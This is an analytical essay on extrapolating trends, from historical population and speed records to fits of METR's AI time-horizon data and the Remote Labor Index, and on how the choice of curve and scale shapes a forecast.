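It gives 430 million people in 1500, which agrees well with the usual estimates, but 115 million in AD 1, well below even the lowest estimate used above. Yakovenko drew the same kind of plot and saw two lines instead of one, with the slope becoming about four times steeper around 1693. The reciprocal plot shows a hyperbola well, but people can still disagree about whether the points lie on one line.

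Nielsen's line for world product, in billions of dollars, is

1/GDP = 0.01716 − 0.000008671t

This reaches zero in 1979 (0.01716/0.000008671). Nielsen writes that the economy has moved to a slower path since about 1950 but is still close to the historical hyperbola. It can't be close to a curve that became infinite decades ago. The problem is hard to see on the plot because large values are squeezed near zero. Economies of $10 trillion and $70 trillion both sit less than 1% of the way from zero to 0.017.

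### Ceilings that growth broke through

In 1920, Pearl and Reed fitted a logistic curve to the population of the United States, choosing the constants so that it passed exactly through the census counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910. The curve had a ceiling of 197.3 million, an r of 3.13% a year and an inflection point in April 1914.

| Year | Pearl and Reed's curve (millions) | Census (millions) |
|---|---|---|
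| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.7 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 150.7 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 203.2 |
| 2020 | 190.3 | 331.4 |

Thirty years after publication, the forecast was off by just over 1%, a smaller error than the population hyperbola's over a similar period. But the baby boom was already under way, and the population passed the predicted maximum in the late 1960s. Immigration later raised it much higher. The curve included nothing about births or migration, so no one could have foreseen either change from its early accuracy.

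The fitted inflection point was only six years before the forecast. Logistic fits tend to put it near the present, and forecasters who draw curves by judgement often do the same. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly projected that annual additions of solar power would level off from about the year of publication. In a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra, each edition's nearly flat line starts higher than the last, because additions kept growing. They more than tripled between 2017 and 2023 alone. The agency describes its projections as scenarios that depend on government policy, not forecasts. That is a reasonable defence of one edition, but a weaker defence of a long run of errors in the same direction.

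The other example is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. Successive editions showed the decline slowing at about the time of writing, but birth rates kept falling. Consistent with this, the UN's 2024 projection for world population in 2100 is 700 million lower than its projection from a decade earlier.

### When the levelling off was real

The air speed record shows the opposite danger. In April 1939, a propeller-driven Messerschmitt set it at 755 km/h. In May 1965, a Lockheed YF-12 jet reached 3,332 km/h. The average growth rate between them was

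ln(3,332/755)/26 = 5.7% a year

so the record was doubling every 12 years. Extended to 2026, this exponential gives about 109,000 km/h, more than twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. The actual record is about 3,530 km/h, and a Lockheed SR-71 set it in 1976.

Astral Codex Ten describes the aircraft speed record as a succession of three or four technologies, each replacing the last as it approached its limit. The succession stopped because nobody had enough economic or political reason to pay for another. Engineers could have estimated the limits of a given type of engine, but the date of the plateau also depended on budgets and demand for faster aircraft, which forecasters could not have inferred from earlier speeds.

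### Superexponential trends in information technology

Computing forecasts are harder to score. In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology*, Nagy, Farmer, Trancik and Gonzales (2011) tested six long series on storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. For all six, they could reject exponential growth at a constant rate at statistically significant levels, but not growth with a falling doubling time. They also questioned whether such trends could last.

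Growth in computing speed per dollar did not keep accelerating. In *Trends in GPU price-performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, a 64-fold gain over the 15 years. Kurzweil's accelerating formula implies a gain of about 26,000-fold over the same period.

Nagy and colleagues may still have been right about the past. Their test covered more than a century, during which computing moved from mechanical to electronic devices, and growth over that whole period probably was superexponential. But rejecting a constant growth rate in the past doesn't show that the rate will keep rising.

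### Expecting a trend to last as long again

Such cases are memorable because the errors were large, so they can't show how often forecasts fail. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated technology trends. It found that growth curves were still popular, but that no method was generally accepted as better than the rest.

In May 2026, Scott Alexander proposed on Astral Codex Ten that forecasters should model the process behind a trend if possible. If they don't know enough to do that, he suggested, they should expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. This fallback rule is often called Lindy's law.

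The rule follows from treating the present as a random moment in the trend's life. Let a be the trend's age and T its total lifetime, and suppose that the fraction already past, u = a/T, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend ends within the next y years if T is less than a + y, which means that u is greater than a/(a + y). The chance of this is

1 − a/(a + y) = y/(a + y)

This equals one half when y = a, so the trend has even odds of lasting at least as long again. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old and gives it a 1 − 7/(7 + 2), or about 22%, chance of ending within two years.

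Alexander also states the rule as an average, but the calculation supports it only as a median. The chance of surviving another y years is 7/(7 + y), which falls so slowly that the average remaining life is infinite. If the chance were (7/(7 + y))² instead, the average would be seven years, but the chance of an end within two years would be 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, nearly double the 22% under the first distribution. A forecaster who knows nothing about the mechanism has little basis for choosing between the two. Alexander admits to not knowing what the assumed distribution would mean for AI.

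The starting date is just as debatable, and Alexander calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. If the trend began with the deep learning results of 2012, it is 14 years old and has a 12.5% chance of ending within two years. If a new trend began two years ago, the chance is 50%.

A more basic objection is that the present may not be a random moment. Alexander imagines a walker passing a geyser with a sign that shows the time since its last eruption. The walker's arrival has nothing to do with the geyser's cycle, so it is reasonable to treat it as a random moment in that cycle. But people start to ask how long a trend will last after it has become impressive, or when they suspect it is slowing, so they are more likely to examine some stages of a trend than others.

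The rule also doesn't account for ageing. A person of 80 should not expect to live to 160, because the risk of death rises with age. Growth towards a ceiling similarly becomes more likely to end as it continues. A quantity that has risen a thousandfold in seven years must rise another thousandfold to stay on trend for seven more. If the money or electricity it needs rises in proportion, a forecaster can often work out whether enough exists, and should then use that calculation instead of the rule.

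The population hyperbola shows that a trend's age alone can be a badly misleading guide to how long it will last. In 1960 the trend seemed to be nearly two thousand years old, so the rule gave it less than a 1% chance of failing within 15 years. Dating the hyperbola from 1700, as Yakovenko does, raises this only to 5%. Growth fell behind the formula in about 15 years. For solar power, though, the rule would have been more accurate than a long run of official projections.

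Even where the rule works, it gives the chance that a trend will change but not the direction of the change. The 22% includes the possibility that progress speeds up, so it isn't the chance of a plateau.

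## What do curve fits to AI time horizons show?

Fits to METR's data show that AI time horizons grew at least exponentially up to early 2026, and faster after 2024 than before. They don't show whether growth will keep speeding up, stay at its new rate or level off. One analysis favoured a hyperbola and another a logistic curve, but neither settles the question, because both compared errors in a way that put the exponential at a disadvantage.

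### How METR computes a time horizon

METR gives AI models software tasks and compares the results with how long the same tasks take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The current set has 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no usable measurement for 29% of them and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

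Each AI model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. This curve has nothing to do with growth over time. It describes how the chance of success, P, falls as the human time for the task, L, rises:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln L)))

Here h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When L equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. For the 80% horizon, e^(−β(ln h − ln L)) has to equal 1/4, which gives

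L = h/4^(1/β)

METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. With β at 0.6, which roughly matches METR's estimates for this model, the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/β), or about 10, which makes it 1.2 hours. The same curve gives a 37% chance of success on a 30-hour task. None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the tests cover very little of the range of task lengths at which the model would usually fail.

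After estimating the horizons, METR plots ln h against each model's release date and fits a straight line by least squares. The slope gives the doubling time. Because the release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, Nguyen and Fithian treat the exponential growth as an entirely empirical finding.

### The record up to May 2026

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. With the revised tasks, the doubling time depended on the fit's start date.

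| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Part of the recent rapid growth in time horizons comes from the new tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was longer, at 109 days. The revision lowered the time horizon estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for newer models, which makes the fitted trend steeper.

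| Model | Released | Horizon on the old tasks | Horizon on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 minutes | – |
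| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon on the new tasks grew about 200-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every four and a half months. (In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent estimates by up to 20%. The table gives the corrected figure only for Opus 4.6.)

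Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called this forecast much too conservative because Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was already half that long. The estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the evidence for the jump was weaker than the point estimate suggests.

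METR added the last point on the plot, Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that progress is still fast but getting harder to measure.

Errors in the horizon estimates matter less for the trend than for any one model. In METR's checks, reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, which is under three months of progress at a doubling time of 4.3 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, or about five months of progress. But an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole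 log plot up or down without changing its slope. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.

An error that grows from older models to newer ones would be more serious, because it could create or hide a bend in the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error. If METR's stronger contractors did the harder tasks, the times for those tasks are too short, and the newest models' horizons are too low compared with those of older models.

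### Why it matters whether the fit uses levels or logarithms

A least-squares fit can minimise the squared errors in the time horizons, measured in minutes, or in their logarithms. The two methods can give very different curves.

Let f be the fitted horizon and e the error in the logarithm, ln h − ln f. For small errors, h − f is about f·e, so

(h − f)² ≈ f²e²

A fit to levels therefore weights each model's proportional error by the square of its horizon. If each model has twice the horizon of the one before, the weights are 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, counting back from the newest. They add up to 4/3, so the newest model gets three quarters of the total weight.

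In METR's old data, the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 32 times that of GPT-4. A fit to the raw horizons gives a 10% error on the newer model the same weight as a 320% error on the older one, because both are about 17 minutes.

Fitting levels makes sense if every horizon is uncertain by about the same number of minutes, and fitting logarithms makes sense if every horizon is uncertain by about the same factor. METR's intervals on the old tasks run from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and from 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5. Logarithms are the better choice here because both intervals extend roughly a factor of two either way, while their widths are very different, at 8 and 213 minutes.

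A comparison between two curves also has to use the same fitting method for both. If one fit minimises errors in minutes and the other minimises errors in the logarithm of minutes, the first will nearly always look better when both are scored in minutes.

### The hyperbola that lost its lead

A hyperbola fitted to AI time horizons and posted on LessWrong in 2025 had a third of the exponential's squared error. It had this advantage because the author fitted the hyperbola to the raw values and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors in raw values.

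Another member of the forum reran the code. For a hyperbola with q = 2, the total squared error was 0.209, against 1.29 for the original exponential. Refitting the exponential to levels cut its error to 0.107, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also had the smaller error when both curves were fitted to logarithms. The author of the original post accepted the correction.

In the post, the author tried several values of q, the exponent in A/(ts − t)^q, and each gave a different singularity date.

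| q | Fitted singularity date |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

On a hyperbola, the time left until the singularity is q/g. The corrected exponential had a g of 1.84 a year. If the data determine g, raising q by 1 should postpone the singularity by 1/1.84 years, or 198 days. The last three steps in the table are close to that, at 193, 195 and 196 days, so the dates come almost entirely from the choice of q.

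The data gave little support to a small q. The squared error kept falling until q reached 40. At that value, each doubling takes only 1.7% less time than the one before, so the hyperbola is practically an exponential. The author set this result aside and preferred a q of 3 or less, partly because similar exponents in physics are usually around 1. When the singularity date for q = 1 arrived, the longest horizon METR had measured was 2.3 hours, for GPT-5.

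### An inflection point in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, from February 2026, reached the opposite conclusion from much the same data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons, measured in minutes, of 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

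This comparison has the same flaw as the hyperbola comparison. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, but the paper scored both curves by their errors in minutes. The gap shrinks when both curves are fitted to the horizons in minutes. For the eight models since 2023 that are on the paper's list and have old-task horizons in METR's tables, the total squared error is then just under 800 for the exponential and just under 400 for the logistic curve. The logistic curve still fits better, but by a factor of two instead of twelve, and it has three adjustable parameters while the exponential has two.

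The logistic curve also achieves this by fitting the older models poorly. In the fit to eight models, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of under half a minute, less than a tenth of the measured 5.4 minutes. That miss adds almost nothing to the total error when error is measured in minutes.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge most of this. They write that the comparison "is not fair" because the curves minimise different errors, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They also call continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

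The paper's curve still implies a ceiling, which can be checked against later models. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is 6 June 2025. The measured horizon was 94 minutes for o3 in April and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so a straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June. The implied ceiling is therefore about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

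Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, 40% above that ceiling. METR published this figure on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, but the model is not among the paper's 15 models. The interval around the estimate, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, includes the ceiling, so this measurement alone does not refute the curve. However, it would have strongly influenced a fit to levels and would probably have moved the inflection point later.

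The result for Opus 4.6 is much stronger evidence against the ceiling. METR measured the model on the new tasks, which had raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives 5.3 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than twice that, and its 95% interval starts at 5.3 hours.

The paper's second model multiplies two logistic factors, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, with inflection points on 21 November 2024 and 6 June 2026. This model and METR's long-run exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, when the paper's model begins to level off. Both forecasts were too low well before then. A 196-day doubling time starting from 173 minutes in November 2025 gives about 6.4 hours in July 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already passed that in February.

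Astral Codex Ten gives the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". This is a little harsh, since the researchers said they were not making a rigorous forecast, but their curve did fail within months. METR objects to logistic fits because small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings when the data cover only the left side of the curve. This is a better argument than METR's other one, that nobody has seen the growth slow down, because a logistic curve far below its ceiling would show no visible slowing either.

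### Four shapes that fit equally well

Fitting a curve to finished horizon estimates ignores how uncertain each estimate is. The statistician Jonas Moss avoided this by fitting the trend directly to the AI models' successes and failures. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, he gives each task a difficulty that depends on how long it takes humans, plus a random amount because two tasks of equal length may not be equally hard. He also gives each AI model an ability, and its chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. The models' abilities follow a curve over time.

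Moss tried fitting a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve. Because difficulty is proportional to the logarithm of human time, a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. The other three curves can bend upward on a log plot, though the S-curve eventually flattens.

Moss compared the four models using a leave-one-out score, which measures how well a model fitted to the rest of the data predicts each omitted result. The scores differed by at most about six points, which Moss treated as no real difference, but the models' forecasts soon diverged. The table gives the average date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length, with 95% intervals.

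| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The S-curve has no row because it almost never reaches even one month.

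The two forecasts diverge further as the time horizon lengthens. They reach a one-month horizon 10 months apart and a 125-year horizon 31 months apart. Going from one month to 125 years is a 1,500-fold increase, or 10.6 doublings. This takes nearly four years on the straight line, at about 4.3 months per doubling, and 25 months on the quadratic, at about 2.4 months per doubling.

The power law could have shown growth speeding up or slowing down, and the fit ruled out slowing. The S-curve can still score equally well because an S-curve in ability is a logistic rise in the logarithm of the horizon, which accelerates on a log plot through the first half of its climb. The horizon could therefore have a ceiling, provided the models have not yet climbed much more than halfway to it on the log scale.

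Moss also fitted a curve with a singularity, using a Bayesian method. This method starts with a prior, the range of dates that the forecaster considers plausible in advance, and multiplies the probability of each date by how well it fits the data. The estimated singularity date hardly moved from the prior because all the dates fit the data about equally well. Whether a forecaster initially expected a singularity around 2030 or 2050, the fit would have left that expectation unchanged.

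The true uncertainty is probably even larger. Moss treated the human times as exact, so the intervals are too narrow. The main fit also left out models from before 2023. Adding them didn't change the overall result, but it revealed a kink in the trend that a smooth curve didn't fit well. A METR researcher commented that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the whole period best.

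The random differences in difficulty matter more for the 80% horizon. An AI model may succeed 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, but much less often on a randomly chosen task of that length, because the hard ones lower its average. Moss estimated that the 80% horizon is roughly ten times longer for tasks of average difficulty than for randomly chosen ones. In summary, Moss wrote that this moves forecasts by no more than about a year, but in Moss's table the date for a one-month horizon moves by 20 months under the exponential, from February 2029 to October 2030. METR staff disputed the size of the gap. Whatever its size, the gap lowers the whole curve and provides little evidence about the curve's shape.

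### Testing the curves on later models

A leave-one-out score is a weak test of a forecast because it omits only one result at a time, and the fit can usually estimate that result from similar tasks and from models released before and after. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used hold-out tests instead.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applied the tests to four measures of ability. These included the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon and the group's own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for a model's ability. Like METR's method, the ECI estimates each model's ability from which tests it passes, but it doesn't convert the result into human time. It can therefore combine very different tests, although Nguyen and Fithian note that the scores are harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about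 130 and GPT-5 about 150.

The third measure combined several mathematics benchmarks. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code, without using outside tools.

For each measure, Epoch AI proceeded as follows:

1. Fit every candidate curve to an early part of the record. For METR's horizons, this first part ended in January 2024.
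2. Use each curve to predict all the later results, and record its errors at several distances, with six months as the main one.
3. Add the next result to the data and repeat.
4. Average the errors, and check whether the ranking changes when some of the data are missing.

A more flexible curve helps here only if it improves the predictions. Epoch AI also prepared each data set in four ways, for example by counting only record-setting models or only the largest developers' main releases, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

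Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, to the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line therefore represents exponential growth in the horizon itself, and an exponential represents double-exponential growth. The hyperbola makes the logarithm infinite at a finite date, which is far more explosive than ordinary hyperbolic growth in the horizon, A/(ts − t)^q, whose logarithm contains −q·ln(ts − t). No candidate had that form, so the tests provide little evidence about ordinary hyperbolic growth. None of the candidates leveled off at a ceiling either.

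Three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index) had accelerated compared with a single straight line from 2023. In all three, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The first prominent example was OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024. Reasoning models scored higher than other models from the start, and their scores then improved two to three times as fast.

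Epoch AI doesn't attribute the break to reasoning alone. Within the same few months, developers also began to use much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, and more computing power for each answer.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Progress there may not have sped up because developers have not trained their models for the benchmark's restricted conditions. But only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts results on this kind of problem into human time and finds that time horizons doubled steadily, about every five months, from June 2023 to February 2026. This is weaker evidence because a language model estimated the human times.

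The contrast with WeirdML suggests that the acceleration may be limited to certain kinds of work. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

### How a break can pass for a hyperbola

A single jump in the growth rate and hyperbolic growth both make a log plot bend upward. After a jump, growth is exponential again, while in hyperbolic growth the growth rate keeps rising.

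Suppose that a quantity doubles every 7 months for two years and then every 3.5 months for another two. Its growth rate doubles once, in the middle of the record. To find a hyperbola that passes through the start, middle and end of this record, let a be half its length and T the time from the middle to the singularity. The logarithm of the hyperbola rises by q·ln((T + a)/T) in the first half and by q·ln(T/(T − a)) in the second. The second rise has to be twice the first, so

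T/(T − a) = ((T + a)/T)²

Multiplying out leaves T² − aT − a² = 0, and the positive solution is

T = a(1 + √5)/2 = 1.62a

If a is two years, the hyperbola's singularity comes 3.2 years after the middle of the record and only 15 months after its end. The exponent q is 4.9. Between the three matching points, the hyperbola differs from the true path by at most a factor of 1.8, which is within the usual interval for a single time horizon. Yet on the true path, the quantity would grow only about 20-fold in those 15 months.

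Epoch AI's tests favoured the break over smooth acceleration, but not by much. On any single measure, several accelerating curves also did well, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. Six months is too short to tell such curves apart. An exponential with a 4-month doubling time grows 2.83-fold in six months. A hyperbola that starts from the same doubling time, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, grows 3.11-fold, which is 10% more.

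The two-line model also benefited from hindsight, which hold-out testing can't remove. Epoch AI chose it in 2026, when people already knew that reasoning models had changed the trend. Nobody fitting curves in early 2024 would have known to draw a second line or where to start it, and the model doesn't predict the next break.

Growth could next slow down or speed up. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, put recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing power and they could no longer expand it so quickly. Later reports point to further acceleration instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic was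 about twice as fast as before.

### What the four analyses establish together

The four analyses overlap heavily in their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent results would be. Together, they still support a few conclusions. Growth had not slowed by early 2026, and the ceiling implied by the one logistic curve with an inflection point in the past was too low. A doubling time of around four months fits the most recent years better than the original estimate of seven months. Growth sped up at about the time the first reasoning models appeared, and the increase is visible in the ECI and in mathematics scores as well as in METR's tasks.

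None of the analyses gives good evidence for a singularity date. The date depended on the chosen exponent in one analysis and on the prior in another. The analyses also don't exclude a ceiling well above 12 hours, since Moss's S-curve fits as well as the other curves and Epoch AI did not test an S-curve. The choice of curve hardly affects a forecast a few months ahead, but it affects a forecast two or three years ahead more than anything in the data does.

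METR's tasks have become too easy for the newest models, so more measurements of the same kind won't settle this question as they normally would. METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the current set that take at least eight hours. The lengths of the rest are estimates, and by METR's own analysis, one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four.

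## Does the shape of a trend depend on the scale of measurement?

The shape of a trend depends on the scale of measurement unless something outside the data fixes the unit. A forecaster can turn any rising curve into any other by relabelling the vertical axis, so "exponential" and "hyperbolic" describe the trend itself only when the unit is fixed. People, dollars and computing operations are fixed units. AI ability has no such unit, so a claim that it is growing exponentially depends partly on how the test converts performance into numbers.

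### Turning one rising curve into another

Let x(t) and y(t) be any two continuous curves that rise throughout the same period. Since x never stands still, it reaches each level at exactly one date. Write t(x) for that date and define

F(x) = y(t(x))

F maps the value of x at each date to the value of y at the same date, so F(x(t)) = y(t). F is increasing because a higher x means a later date, and a later date means a higher y. Replacing each label x on the axis with F(x) therefore turns the first curve into the second and keeps the levels in the same order.

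Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, so that t(x) = log₂x. To turn it into the hyperbola 10/(10 − t), use

F(x) = 10/(10 − log₂x)

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year grows exponentially, but relabelling each level x as 10/(10 − log₂ x) turns its curve into a hyperbola. The level 32, reached in year 5, becomes 2, and the level 512, reached in year 9, becomes 10. The level 1,024 becomes infinity, although the quantity only doubles again in year 10. Relabelling x as x/(x + c), where c is a positive constant, turns the same exponential into a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1.

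If we replace a measure x with y = F(x), then y' = F'(x)x', so the relative growth rate g is multiplied by xF'(x)/F(x). This multiplier is constant only when F is a power function, Cx^k, and then it equals k. Changing from kilograms to pounds (k = 1) therefore leaves g unchanged, and changing from the side of a square to its area (k = 2) doubles g at every date. Under either change, exponential growth stays exponential and hyperbolic growth stays hyperbolic. Other changes of measure can make a constant growth rate rise or fall.

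People and computing operations have natural units because they add up. Two towns of 50,000 people have 100,000 in total. Dollars also add up, after a correction for inflation. Test scores don't, since two AI models that each score 40% don't combine into a model that scores 80%.

Relabelling a scale without changing the order of its values doesn't affect which of two models did better, when a trend passed a given level, or whether the trend has stopped rising.

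### Scores that can't pass 100%

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. Suppose that the chance of success, P, depends on the gap between the model's ability, a, and the task's difficulty, d:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − d)))

Psychometricians, who study tests, call this the Rasch model. If ability grows steadily, as a = rt, then P follows a logistic curve with its inflection point at t = d/r. The score levels off even though ability keeps growing at the same rate.

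The odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal e^(a − d). Taking logarithms gives the log-odds:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a − d

In this model the log-odds rise in a straight line, without a ceiling or a floor.

Guessing on a multiple-choice test gives scores a floor above zero, and a logistic curve that rises from such a floor is superexponential at first. In the table, ability starts four units below the difficulty of the questions and rises by one unit a year.

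| Year | Score without guessing | Growth over the year | Score with four options | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | – | 26.3% | – |
| 1 | 4.7% | 164% | 28.6% | 8% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 151% | 33.9% | 19% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 126% | 45.2% | 33% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 86% | 62.5% | 38% |
| 5 | 73.1% | 46% | 79.8% | 28% |
| 6 | 88.1% | 20% | 91.1% | 14% |

When ability grows at a constant pace and scores without guessing follow a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate of those scores falls from the start. If guessing alone earns 25%, the same growth in ability produces a percentage growth rate that rises until the score is about 50% and then falls. Subtracting this 25% floor and rescaling, (score − 0.25)/0.75, recovers the scores without guessing.

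Log-odds don't remove every distortion. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, the average score is a mixture of S-curves with different inflection points, and its log-odds no longer follow a straight line. Faulty questions also lower the highest achievable score. Thomas Kwa of METR warns that such a benchmark could saturate at 98%, which would make every model's time horizon at 99% reliability come out as zero. With that 98% limit, a perfect model's log-odds would be only 3.9.

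### The Remote Labor Index on three scales

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

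The log-odds of these scores are −3.66, −1.32 and −0.35.

| Step | In percentage points | As a ratio | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2.5% to 21% | +18.5 | 8.4-fold | +2.34 |
| From 21% to 41.3% | +20.3 | 2.0-fold | +0.97 |

The second step is slightly larger in percentage points, but the first is more than twice as large in log-odds, and the difference is even greater when the steps are compared as ratios.

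Whether progress sped up also depends on dates. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) gives 1 September 2026 as the release date of Fable 5.1, which scored 17.9%. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) covered its successor, Fable 5.2, on 10 November. The best score thus took about ten months to rise from 2.5% to Fable 5.1's level, and Anthropic's models then took ten weeks to reach 41.3%.

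| Scale | Monthly pace up to Fable 5.1 | Monthly pace from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 1.5 | 10.2 | 6.6-fold |
| Logarithm of the score | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.8-fold |
| Log-odds | 0.21 | 0.51 | 2.4-fold |

The trend accelerates on all three scales, but the size of the acceleration depends on the scale. A single model release accounts for the entire second period.

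Changes in the test account for some of the earlier gain. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Fable 5 in July 2026, after the agents received better tools, larger budgets and a second agent that criticises drafts. The launch score of 2.5% is also imprecise, because it represents only six successes in the index's 240 projects. Log-odds magnify errors near the ends of the scale, so one more success would have raised the launch score's log-odds by 0.16, compared with only 0.02 at 41.3%.

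### Equal multiples of a time horizon are unequal steps

Time horizons only partly avoid this problem. They are measured in minutes, a real unit, so "the horizon is growing exponentially" is a definite claim. But the minutes are how long the tasks take people, and a task that takes people twice as long needn't be harder for an AI by any fixed amount.

The conversion from scores to horizons shows where the exponential comes from. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from 2025, pointed out a shortcut for tasks whose lengths are spread evenly on a log scale. The 50% horizon is then almost the same as the task length at the percentile given by the model's overall score. If the longest task is 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a model that solves a fraction s of the tasks has a horizon of about

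h = (shortest length) × 10,000^s

Each additional 7.5 percentage points doubles the horizon (ln 2/ln 10,000 = 0.075), so scores that rise linearly produce horizons that rise exponentially. The exponential trend is still informative, because people's working times don't depend on how AI models perform. It means successive doublings of the time people need have been about equally hard for AI.

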